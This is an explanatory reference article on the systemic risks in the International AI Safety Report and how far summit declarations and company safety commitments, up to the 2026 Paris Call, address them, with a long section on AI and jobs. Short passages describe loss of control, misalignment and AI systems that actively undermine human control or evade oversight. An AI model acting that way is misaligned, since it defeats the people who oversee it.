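# Systemic risks in the International AI Safety Report that have no matching agreed measures

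## What does the International AI Safety Report count as a systemic risk?

The *International AI Safety Report* by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) surveys the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, which is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents. It covers what such AI can do, what risks it poses and which techniques reduce them. It lists six of the risks under the heading "systemic risks", from job losses to copyright infringement. Governments have signed declarations about AI at a series of international summits, and the companies that build it have made safety promises. Any agreed measures against the six risks have to come from texts like these, because the experts who wrote the Report were not authorised to propose any.

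The Report originated at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support an independent and inclusive report on the state of the science, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). As host, the UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to deliver it. An interim version came out in May 2024 for the second summit, in Seoul. The full Report followed in January 2025, shortly before the third summit, in Paris.

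Ninety-six experts contributed to the report. The UK government's web page for it, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), rounds this number up to 100. The experts include an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies). China and the United States each have a member on the panel. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the text, but the writers had full discretion over its content.

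The Report "does not recommend specific policies" because the UK government's published principles and procedures for the series require reports to be neutral on policy issues and rule out policy recommendations. The discussion of each risk closes with a paragraph on the challenges that policymakers face. On job losses, for instance, Bengio and the other experts wrote that governments have to balance innovation against the protection of workers, but left governments to decide how. The lack of an agreed measure against a risk is therefore not a failing of the Report.

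### Three classes of risk

The International AI Safety Report groups risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use covers deliberate harm, such as imitating a voice to commit fraud, spreading propaganda, hacking, or seeking help with a biological or chemical weapon. Malfunctions cover harm that arises when a system fails to work as its developer or user intended, such as when a chatbot gives false medical advice or a model favours one group of people over another.

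The International AI Safety Report describes systemic risks as risks that come from the widespread deployment of general-purpose AI and lie "beyond the capabilities of individual models". The Report takes this wording from a call for research grants by the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that also helped run the Report's secretariat. A model can work exactly as its developer planned and still add to a systemic risk. For example, if an insurer needs fewer claims clerks because its software handles claims well, the software has not malfunctioned and nobody has misused it.

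The six systemic risks are these:

- Labour-market disruption. General-purpose AI can take over complex mental work in many sectors at once, so many people could lose their current jobs or earn less. Many economists expect new jobs and rising demand elsewhere to make up for part of the loss, or possibly all of it.
- The AI R&D divide. A few Western countries and China carry out most of the research and development, largely because few others can pay for the computing power. Much of the world may come to depend on them.
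- Market concentration and single points of failure. A small number of companies dominate the market for general-purpose AI. If banks and hospitals all rely on the same few models, one bug can disrupt them simultaneously.
- Environmental harm. Developing and running AI takes growing amounts of energy, water and raw materials, and gains in efficiency have not kept up with demand.
- Loss of privacy. Models can leak personal data from their training material or from conversations with users. People with bad intentions can also use AI to piece together private facts about someone.
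- Copyright infringement. Developers train models on creative works, often without the creators' consent, and the models sometimes reproduce parts of them. The law differs between countries and courts are still working it out. Developers who fear lawsuits disclose less about their training data, which makes it harder for outside researchers to study the safety of the models.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already included the same six themes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower scope and does not include all six.

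Global inequality does not have its own heading among the six, but the report discusses it twice as a consequence of other risks. In the discussion of labour markets, Bengio and the other experts expected rich countries to gain more from using AI because they have better digital infrastructure and more office work that AI can speed up. Firms there may also find it cheaper to automate a task at home than to send it abroad, which would close off a route by which poorer countries have developed. In the discussion of the R&D divide, inequality comes from differences in who can build AI. These problems are separate, since a country could use AI throughout its economy and still depend entirely on foreign companies for the models.

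The classes overlap. The privacy risk includes people deliberately using AI to violate someone's privacy, which would fit equally well under malicious use. A privacy leak can also be a malfunction in the ordinary sense, such as when a model recites a patient's medical record to a stranger.

### Why loss of control is not on the list

The Report lists loss of control under malfunctions, with unreliable answers and bias, rather than under systemic risks. The 2026 edition keeps it under malfunctions. Loss of control refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Few risks would affect society more broadly, and some researchers believe the outcome could be the marginalisation or even the extinction of humanity.

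Loss of control fits under malfunctions because the Report classifies risks by cause rather than size. Most research on loss of control concerns misalignment, a tendency of an AI system to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what its developers and users intend. Misalignment is a malfunction in the Report's sense, however large the consequences.

Passive loss of control fits less well. It occurs when people hand over important decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, because they trust the systems, because the systems work too fast to follow, or because a competitor has done the same. No AI system has to resist human control for this to happen. It looks much like a systemic risk, since it depends on how widely and carelessly people use AI. The International AI Safety Report describes the passive variety briefly, notes that it has received particularly little study, and devotes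 the rest of the discussion to systems that actively undermine human control.

### The EU sense of "systemic risk"

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines systemic risk differently, as a "risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose ...". The International AI Safety Report quotes this definition in its glossary to warn readers about the difference. The two definitions are nearly opposite, because the Report uses the term for risks that go beyond what individual models can do, while the Act uses it for risks that stem from what the most advanced models can do.

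The Act obliges the providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU sense. One way to comply is to follow the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) concerns only providers of models with systemic risk in this sense. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the independent experts who led the drafting of that chapter called the Code voluntary and named OpenAI's o3 as one of the models that the duties covered at the time.

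Providers who follow the chapter must always assess four specified risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The list took some time to settle. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters "seesawed" on the definition. Set against the Report's classes, the final four look like this:

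| Risk | Class in the Report | One of the four specified risks in the EU sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | Malicious use | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Malicious use | Yes |
| Manipulation | Malicious use | Yes |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Yes |
| Labour-market disruption | Systemic risk | No |
| AI R&D divide | Systemic risk | No |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Systemic risk | No |
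| Environmental harm | Systemic risk | No |
| Loss of privacy | Systemic risk | No |
| Copyright infringement | Systemic risk | No |

The two lists have no entry in common, but the separation is a little less strict than the table suggests, because providers must also look for other risks of their models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the broad types of risk as public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. A privacy violation could fall under fundamental rights. A provider might even count mass unemployment under "societal well-being", but only if it came specifically from the high-impact capabilities of advanced models, and job losses are not among the risks that every provider has to assess. Copyright has a separate chapter in the Code, outside the rules on systemic risk in the EU sense.

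The Report counts job losses as a systemic risk, but the European Commission used the term differently in its press release on the Code. The Commission's examples were risks to fundamental rights and safety, including easier access to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model. "The AI Act mandates that model providers assess and mitigate these systemic risks," the Commission wrote, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A company could deal with all of those risks and have no plan for dismissed workers. A trade-union official who knows the term from the Report might accuse that company of neglecting systemic risks. The company could reply that it has assessed every systemic risk the Code specifies, and each side would be right in its own sense of the term.

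### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding when to act on a risk of any class face what Bengio and the other experts called the evidence dilemma. AI's abilities can advance in sudden jumps, and the experts' example is cheating with AI in education, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Evidence about the resulting harm, however, builds up slowly. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for firm evidence, the harm may arrive before any protection is ready, when it may be too late to mitigate.

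The Report's experts stopped taking in new evidence on 5 December 2024. Before the Report was published the next month, OpenAI shared early test results for o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front of the Report, admitting that until recently he had thought such a result was out of reach.

Companies and governments have tried to ease the dilemma. Some of their frameworks set a trigger in advance, so that specific safeguards follow as soon as new evidence of a risk appears. Others require a developer to show evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Both approaches work best when someone can test the model for the risk, for example by checking whether it helps a novice make a weapon. They work poorly for job losses, because no test before release can establish how many people will lose their work. That number depends on how quickly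 businesses adopt the technology and on whether demand for human labour rises elsewhere. For labour markets, the experts pointed to slower tools, such as statistics on adoption in each sector, on wages and on the skills that employers ask for.

The dilemma also does not affect all six systemic risks equally. The experts counted privacy violations among the already well-established harms, although researchers had found no evidence of widespread violations. For environmental risks, much of the missing evidence is information that companies hold but do not publish, such as how much of a data centre's energy use comes from general-purpose AI. Those figures will not become available with time unless someone requires companies to disclose them.

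### What the part on risk management leaves out

The last of the Report's three main parts, "Technical approaches to risk management", deals mostly with steps a developer can take, such as testing a model before release, training it to behave more safely, monitoring its use, and removing personal data from the training material. Regulators can require many of these steps. This part also covers a few organisational practices, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

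This selection suits malicious use and malfunctions. Bengio and the other experts favoured layering several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses, which engineers call defence in depth. They conceded that such methods are "not generally sufficient to manage more complex systemic risks". The report's discussions of loss of control, privacy and copyright each end with a list of relevant risk-management practices, but those of labour markets, the R&D divide, market concentration and the environment do not. Market concentration and the environment are partial exceptions. The pages on market concentration refer readers to the technical part for ways to make individual models less likely to fail, and the pages on the environment describe remedies such as cleaner electricity and more efficient hardware.

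The International AI Safety Report largely leaves out labour and competition policy. A developer can train a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but training can't determine how many clerks an insurer employs or whether a large company may buy a small rival. Employers, labour ministries and competition authorities make those decisions. The report mentions retraining for displaced workers but notes that evidence for its effectiveness is limited. It also notes that dominant companies often become interested in buying small AI firms that have grown with the help of funding. Its section on risk management, however, treats competition mainly as a pressure that leads developers to spend less on safety.

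## What have governments and AI companies agreed to, and when does a promise match a risk?

Governments and AI companies wrote down their shared intentions about AI at four summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and again at a meeting in Paris in November 2026. None of the texts is a treaty, so a government that ignores one breaks no law, and the companies' promises are voluntary. How far a text addresses a risk therefore depends on its exact wording and who signed it.

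| Document | Signers | Notable absentees | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Russia | Misuse and loss of control of the most advanced models |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation, inclusivity |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies; 20 by November 2025 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Severe risks from the most advanced models |
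| Paris Statement, February 2025 | China, France and India, among others | United States, United Kingdom | Access to AI, work, energy, market concentration |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations (21 February 2026) | None of the United States, China, the EU or the UK | Access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | Leading AI developers and Indian companies | | Data on how people use AI; testing in more languages |
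| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies (10 November 2026) | United States, China, Google, Meta | Testing, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The United States, China and India were among the signers of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signers were mainly concerned with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They feared that people would misuse such models or lose control of them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. A single sentence lists fairness, bias, privacy and several other concerns. The signers agreed that all of these were urgent, but did not say what anyone would do about them.

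The countries committed to fairly little. They resolved to identify risks together and support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They also planned to build "respective risk-based policies", which left each country to write its own. The only date they set was for meeting again in 2024.

Four developers made a separate promise at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

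The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced several texts with different signers, so a count of "Seoul signatories" means little unless the text is specified. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces three of them. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety research on 21 May. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer Ministerial Statement the next day. China is on neither list, but it signed the next summit's text in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation. Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley, is also missing from both Seoul lists.

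In the Declaration, the leaders treated innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety. The annex expresses a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. The ministers were more specific, describing two capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous: helping non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They also planned to work out, with companies and researchers, the thresholds at which such risks become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France, but the statement from that summit contains no thresholds.

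The ministers also mentioned several of the Report's systemic risks, including energy use and the retraining of workers. They mostly encouraged companies to act on these risks or welcomed efforts to explore measures.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The full text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered undertakings, all about assessing and limiting severe risks from a company's own models. The promise closest to the Report's systemic risks is to "prioritize research on societal risks", which appears in a list of good practices in the preamble.

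### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described a shift there from safety to economic opportunity. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, circulated the summit's statement a few days beforehand, with the number of participating countries still blank. That version, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists six priorities, including narrower digital divides, innovation without market concentration, a good future for work, and AI that is sustainable for the planet. In a short paragraph on safety near the end, the participants praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

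The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. A year later, both endorsed the declaration of the fourth summit, in New Delhi. The Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal printed the full text (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). The headline mentions 88 countries, but the 88 in the article are "countries and international organizations", including the EU.

The two texts cover much of the same ground, so their verbs can fairly be compared. In Paris, the participants wrote that they had "launched concrete actions". Founding members had "launched" a platform and incubator for public interest AI, to support shared projects in data, computing power and training. The summit's discussion of energy had led to "welcoming an observatory" (a research body that tracks a trend) on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. The wording on jobs was weaker, with participants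 writing that they "recognize the need" for better shared knowledge through a network of observatories.

In New Delhi, the signers "take note of" something that others had prepared six times, including a charter on access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on workforce development. They did not launch anything. Taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists, which a government can do without intending to follow it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text and once in the Paris one. The charter, for example, is "a voluntary and non-binding framework".

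The contrast has limits. The Paris Statement was no more binding than the New Delhi Declaration, and "launched" applied only to the platform's founding members, so the word did not commit a country that signed the statement without joining them. Still, the founding members had started a platform that a journalist could later look for.

The softer wording probably made the New Delhi text easier for Washington to endorse. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in a speech at the summit and urged countries to build on American technology instead. Nolan also wrote that the declaration gave little operational detail and avoided the fact that a few economies and corporations hold the computing power, data and expertise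 for the most advanced models.

At the same summit, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies. The companies agreed to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to test their models better in languages and cultures that developers have tended to neglect. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, was more critical. He said that child safety, national security and loss of control had all come up in the corridors, but none had reached the official outcome.

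### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting of 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments, companies and research groups all signed the same text, whereas in Seoul and New Delhi the companies had signed separately.

Official lists of the signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society bodies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. According to Canada's page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements, which explains the additions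 but not Sakana AI's absence.

The wording also varies slightly between versions. The Dutch version and the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), both call for quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version has the same sentence but leaves out "verification".

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

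The signers returned to the concerns raised at Bletchley: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Developers committed to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training. They also agreed to support independent testing, but qualified this twice in the same sentence, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate". Governments committed to offer whistleblowers safe channels, but only recognised the need for clear laws on liability for large-scale damage. The text has no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. Stanciuc reported that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained the text was too weak.

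The Paris Call uses the phrase "systemic risks" twice without defining it. The phrase appears in discussions of rapid alerts about serious incidents and concerns that whistleblowers might raise, so the signers probably meant something closer to the EU sense. The text does not mention jobs, market concentration, energy use, privacy or copyright.

### A scale for comparing promises with risks

The words "jobs" and "energy" each appear in several of these documents, but their presence alone doesn't show whether anyone agreed to do anything. The coverage scale below separates five degrees of commitment. It was made for this reference, and no government or company has adopted it.

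| Step | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The document does not mention the risk. | Copyright in the Bletchley Declaration |
| Named | The document mentions the risk without any act to address it. | Market concentration in the Paris Statement |
| Studied or advised | What the signers promise is information or guidance. | The network of job-market observatories in the Paris Statement |
| Promised | An identified party undertakes a specific act. | Shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call |
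| Enforceable | Breach has a legal consequence. | California's fines for developers that violate their own safety frameworks |

Each rating applies to one risk in one document. The Paris Call is rated "promised" for loss of control and "absent" for job losses, and an average of the two would be meaningless. A promise matches a risk if it is rated "promised" or higher for that risk.

Some passages are hard to classify. The ministers in Seoul named an act when they encouraged developers to consider their energy consumption, but this counts as advice because the developers had not agreed to it and the ministers promised nothing themselves. The New Delhi promise to publish usage data is harder to classify because identified companies committed to a specific act. However, they promised only information about AI's effects on work, and the data alone will not keep anyone in a job or find them a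 new one. For job losses, the promise is therefore still classified as "studied or advised".

A promise to adopt a frontier safety framework is a promise to act, even though the framework is itself a document. In this published plan, a developer sets rules for its own conduct by stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under the Seoul commitments, those rules must cover what the company will do when a model crosses a threshold, up to not releasing the model at all.

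Phrases such as "where appropriate" do not lower a rating by themselves, because nearly every diplomatic text uses them often. But they make it harder to prove that someone broke a promise, as does the lack of a deadline.

The scale measures only how firmly the signers of a document committed themselves, not whether a measure works. A rule that imposes heavy fines for failing to file a form would rate as enforceable even if the form protected nobody. A country with a low rating may still be using its own laws and budgets to deal with a risk that its diplomats never raised at a summit.

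### A worked example: the Seoul promise to publish

The Seoul companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. This promise is an unusually good test case for the scale because it has named parties, a specific act and a date, and several groups later checked whether the companies kept it.

In its framework, each company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they publicly explained why. The promise rates as "promised" on the scale for the severe risks that the frameworks cover. It doesn't cover the Report's six systemic risks unless a company chooses to include them.

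Sixteen companies made the promise in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the government added more organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began. Comparing the original list with later ones suggests that four companies joined later: the chipmaker NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

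#### Who complied

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, made the first count days after the deadline. It graded the 16 original signers and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Even companies that had published something, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had vague thresholds. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, divided the same results into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.

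At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to an update to the Report that the UK government issued that month. More than half of the 12 did so in 2025, either in the last weeks before the deadline or after it.

Two studies from the end of that year covered the signers that had still not kept the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight out of 20, including all three Chinese signers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks from 12 signers and named six that had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. The other two of the eight appear to be IBM and Samsung Electronics, which signed in May 2024 but are in neither of the second study's groups.

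On either count, 12 of 20 companies (60%) had complied, and ten of those 12 were original signers. Ten is also the number that had earned full or partial credit in February, which suggests that few if any of the companies that missed the deadline altogether complied later.

#### How much the published frameworks commit a company to

Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI assessed how much companies had committed to in the 12 frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scored 0% if the framework did not mention it, 50% if the framework covered it moderately well with important gaps, and 100% if the coverage was exemplary. Firm wording ("we will") scored higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider").

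Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

There are reasons for some caution about these figures. The researchers chose a deliberately demanding benchmark, from industries with decades of practice, and conceded that scoring involves judgement. A different method also changes the ranking. Meta scored 21% in their study and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch, which covers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, which took third place. They scored only what companies had written down, so a company with careful habits but a short document would do badly.

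xAI counts among the 12 companies that complied, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on its model tests, after committing in its framework to share the results. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

#### What followed for the others

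Companies that published no framework faced no formal consequences. The Seoul commitments contain no penalties or complaints procedure, and they do not assign anyone to check compliance. Watchdog groups and researchers chose to check it themselves, but the only sanction they had was a bad grade.

A company could still take part in later meetings after a bad grade. Mistral AI, one of the six companies that Stelling and colleagues named, signed the Paris Call in November 2026. In it, the signers credited the Seoul commitments with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation.

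The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their published pledges to pause if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of them had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies, largely on public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral AI, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safety controls.

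It is debatable whether the weaker pledges break the Seoul promise. A pause that depends on competitors is hard to reconcile with a commitment not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the threshold. But the companies had kept the right to revise their approach if they explained why. Stelling and colleagues found that earlier revisions had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. The companies that made those revisions had arguably failed to meet their own condition.

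The Seoul promise fits what the UK government's update reported about voluntary commitments in general. In one study the update cited, companies had kept earlier promises unevenly. They did best at marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst at securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

Lawmakers have since made part of the promise a legal obligation. California's SB-53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework, and a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. What counts as a violation remains unclear, as Stelling and colleagues noted. In the EU, companies that sign the AI Act's Code of Practice must submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. For companies covered by these laws, an act that rated as "promised" under the Seoul commitments now rates as "enforceable".

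## What has been agreed about job losses from AI?

At the summits in Paris and New Delhi, governments agreed to share knowledge about AI's effects on work and took note of advice on retraining. AI companies promised to publish data on how people use their products. Nobody promised to prevent job losses or to support people who lose their jobs. Some countries and companies have gone further on their own, but mostly by teaching people to use AI.

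### How AI could change jobs and wages

General-purpose AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, according to a study cited in the Report. These figures count every job in which AI can perform or assist with some of the tasks, so they are not forecasts of unemployment. They include a lawyer who drafts contracts faster with a chatbot as well as a copywriter who has lost clients to AI. The share is higher in rich countries because more people there do mental work. According to another study, the percentage of women's jobs at risk is twice that of men's.

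AI can raise or lower wages. It tends to raise them where it complements workers by making their labour more productive. In one study, customer service agents became 14% more productive on average with an AI assistant. Workers can also gain indirectly if AI creates new occupations, or if it makes the economy grow and employers need more people for tasks that it can't yet do.

Wages tend to fall where AI replaces workers, because AI adds to the supply of the skills they sell. On one online labour market, ChatGPT reduced the number of writing jobs by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of its release.

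When AI makes workers more productive, whether they keep their jobs depends on how much more of their service people want once it gets cheaper. This differs from one trade to the next. Suppose AI lets each translator at an agency finish twice as many pages a day, and the agency lowers its prices. If customers then order twice as many pages, the agency needs as many translators as before. If orders rise by only half, it needs three quarters of them (1.5 divided by 2).

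The effect on jobs and pay also depends on which tasks AI takes over, according to research Bengio and colleagues described in the 2026 edition. If AI takes over the expert tasks in a job, less skilled people can do the rest, so employment grows while pay falls. If it takes over the simple tasks, only the difficult ones remain, so pay rises while the number of jobs falls.

AI agents could speed up all of these changes. An agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little or no human oversight. A chatbot can write a payment reminder, but a clerk still has to find the overdue invoice, send the letter and record the reply. An agent could do all of this, which would make it cheaper than a system that needs constant supervision. Companies would come under pressure to adopt agents once their competitors had, leaving governments less time to prepare.

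Automation may also shift income from labour to capital. When a business spends less on salaries and more on software, money that used to go to its employees goes to its shareholders and those of its AI supplier. Labour's share of global income fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022. A tenth of earners typically receive most of the income from capital, so a further shift would widen inequality even if nobody became unemployed.

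Bengio and the other experts had reason to take involuntary job loss seriously, whatever its cause. Even people who found new work earned an estimated 5% to 30% less, for as long as 20 years after the dismissal. Other research found that losing a job raises the risk of death within the following year by 50% to 100%.

### Why economists disagree

Some economists think AI could automate much of human work and push wages down within ten years. Others do not expect a sudden change. The two groups disagree mainly about whether AI will eventually do nearly everything people do, and more cheaply.

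In the past, machines took over some tasks and people moved to others, many of them new. Average wages rose in the long run, although many displaced workers suffered great hardship. Economists who expect the same again assume that people will keep an advantage at some tasks. If AI can learn a new task as quickly and cheaply as a person can, that assumption fails, and a growing economy creates more work for AI rather than for people.

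Economists also disagree about how quickly employers will adopt AI. Even a very capable system won't replace workers until employers install it, and installing it can cost more than it saves. One study estimated that businesses could profitably automate only 23% of the visual tasks that computers could technically do. Earlier technologies took decades to spread through the economy, but general-purpose AI seems to be spreading faster. The share of American workers who use it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025.

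Firms that use AI don't always cut jobs, however. The Report cites a survey in which 27% of the firms that used AI had replaced some of their workers' tasks with it. Only 5% reported a change in employment as a result, and more than half of those changes were increases.

Researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford and other institutions surveyed five groups, including academic economists and employees of leading AI companies, about AI's economic effects. Economists expected AI to raise growth but not transform the economy for now, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026).

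### What the employment data show

Studies of whole economies have found little effect so far. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites national studies from the United States and Denmark that found no link between AI and overall employment. Some studies measure how much people use AI, but most rely on "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with.

Research on narrower groups has found losses. Demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while demand for machine learning programmers rose 24%. In the UK, firms highly exposed to AI slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions.

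The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied a fixed group of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026.

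| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |

Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was at 89% of its 2022 level. If it had kept pace with that of their peers, it would have reached 110%, so it was 19% lower than it would have been (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025, the gap was 15%.

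The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the rate fell at least as much as it did for young people in the least exposed occupations. AI may have taken over the routine, easily checked work that used to justify hiring beginners, while experienced staff rely more on knowledge that nobody has written down.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to separate AI that replaces people from AI that assists them. They used the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's published statistics on what people use its Claude models for. Anthropic links conversations to occupations and estimates whether users are handing over a task or getting help with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where people mostly handed over tasks, but there was no similar pattern where they mostly got help. For workers over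 40, greater use of AI for help was associated with slightly higher employment.

The researchers stressed that they had not shown AI to be the cause. Education is the biggest complication. Young people's employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to nine points, and adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to eight, which is small enough to be due to chance. Something other than AI may be reducing employment among graduates. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

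Other reasons for caution are that the ADP sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to be typical of the country, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also moved apart during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, but they were roughly back in their old positions by November 2022. The gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations.

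Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no comparable damage in unemployment figures. They used the US government's monthly household survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but did not officially qualify as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant.

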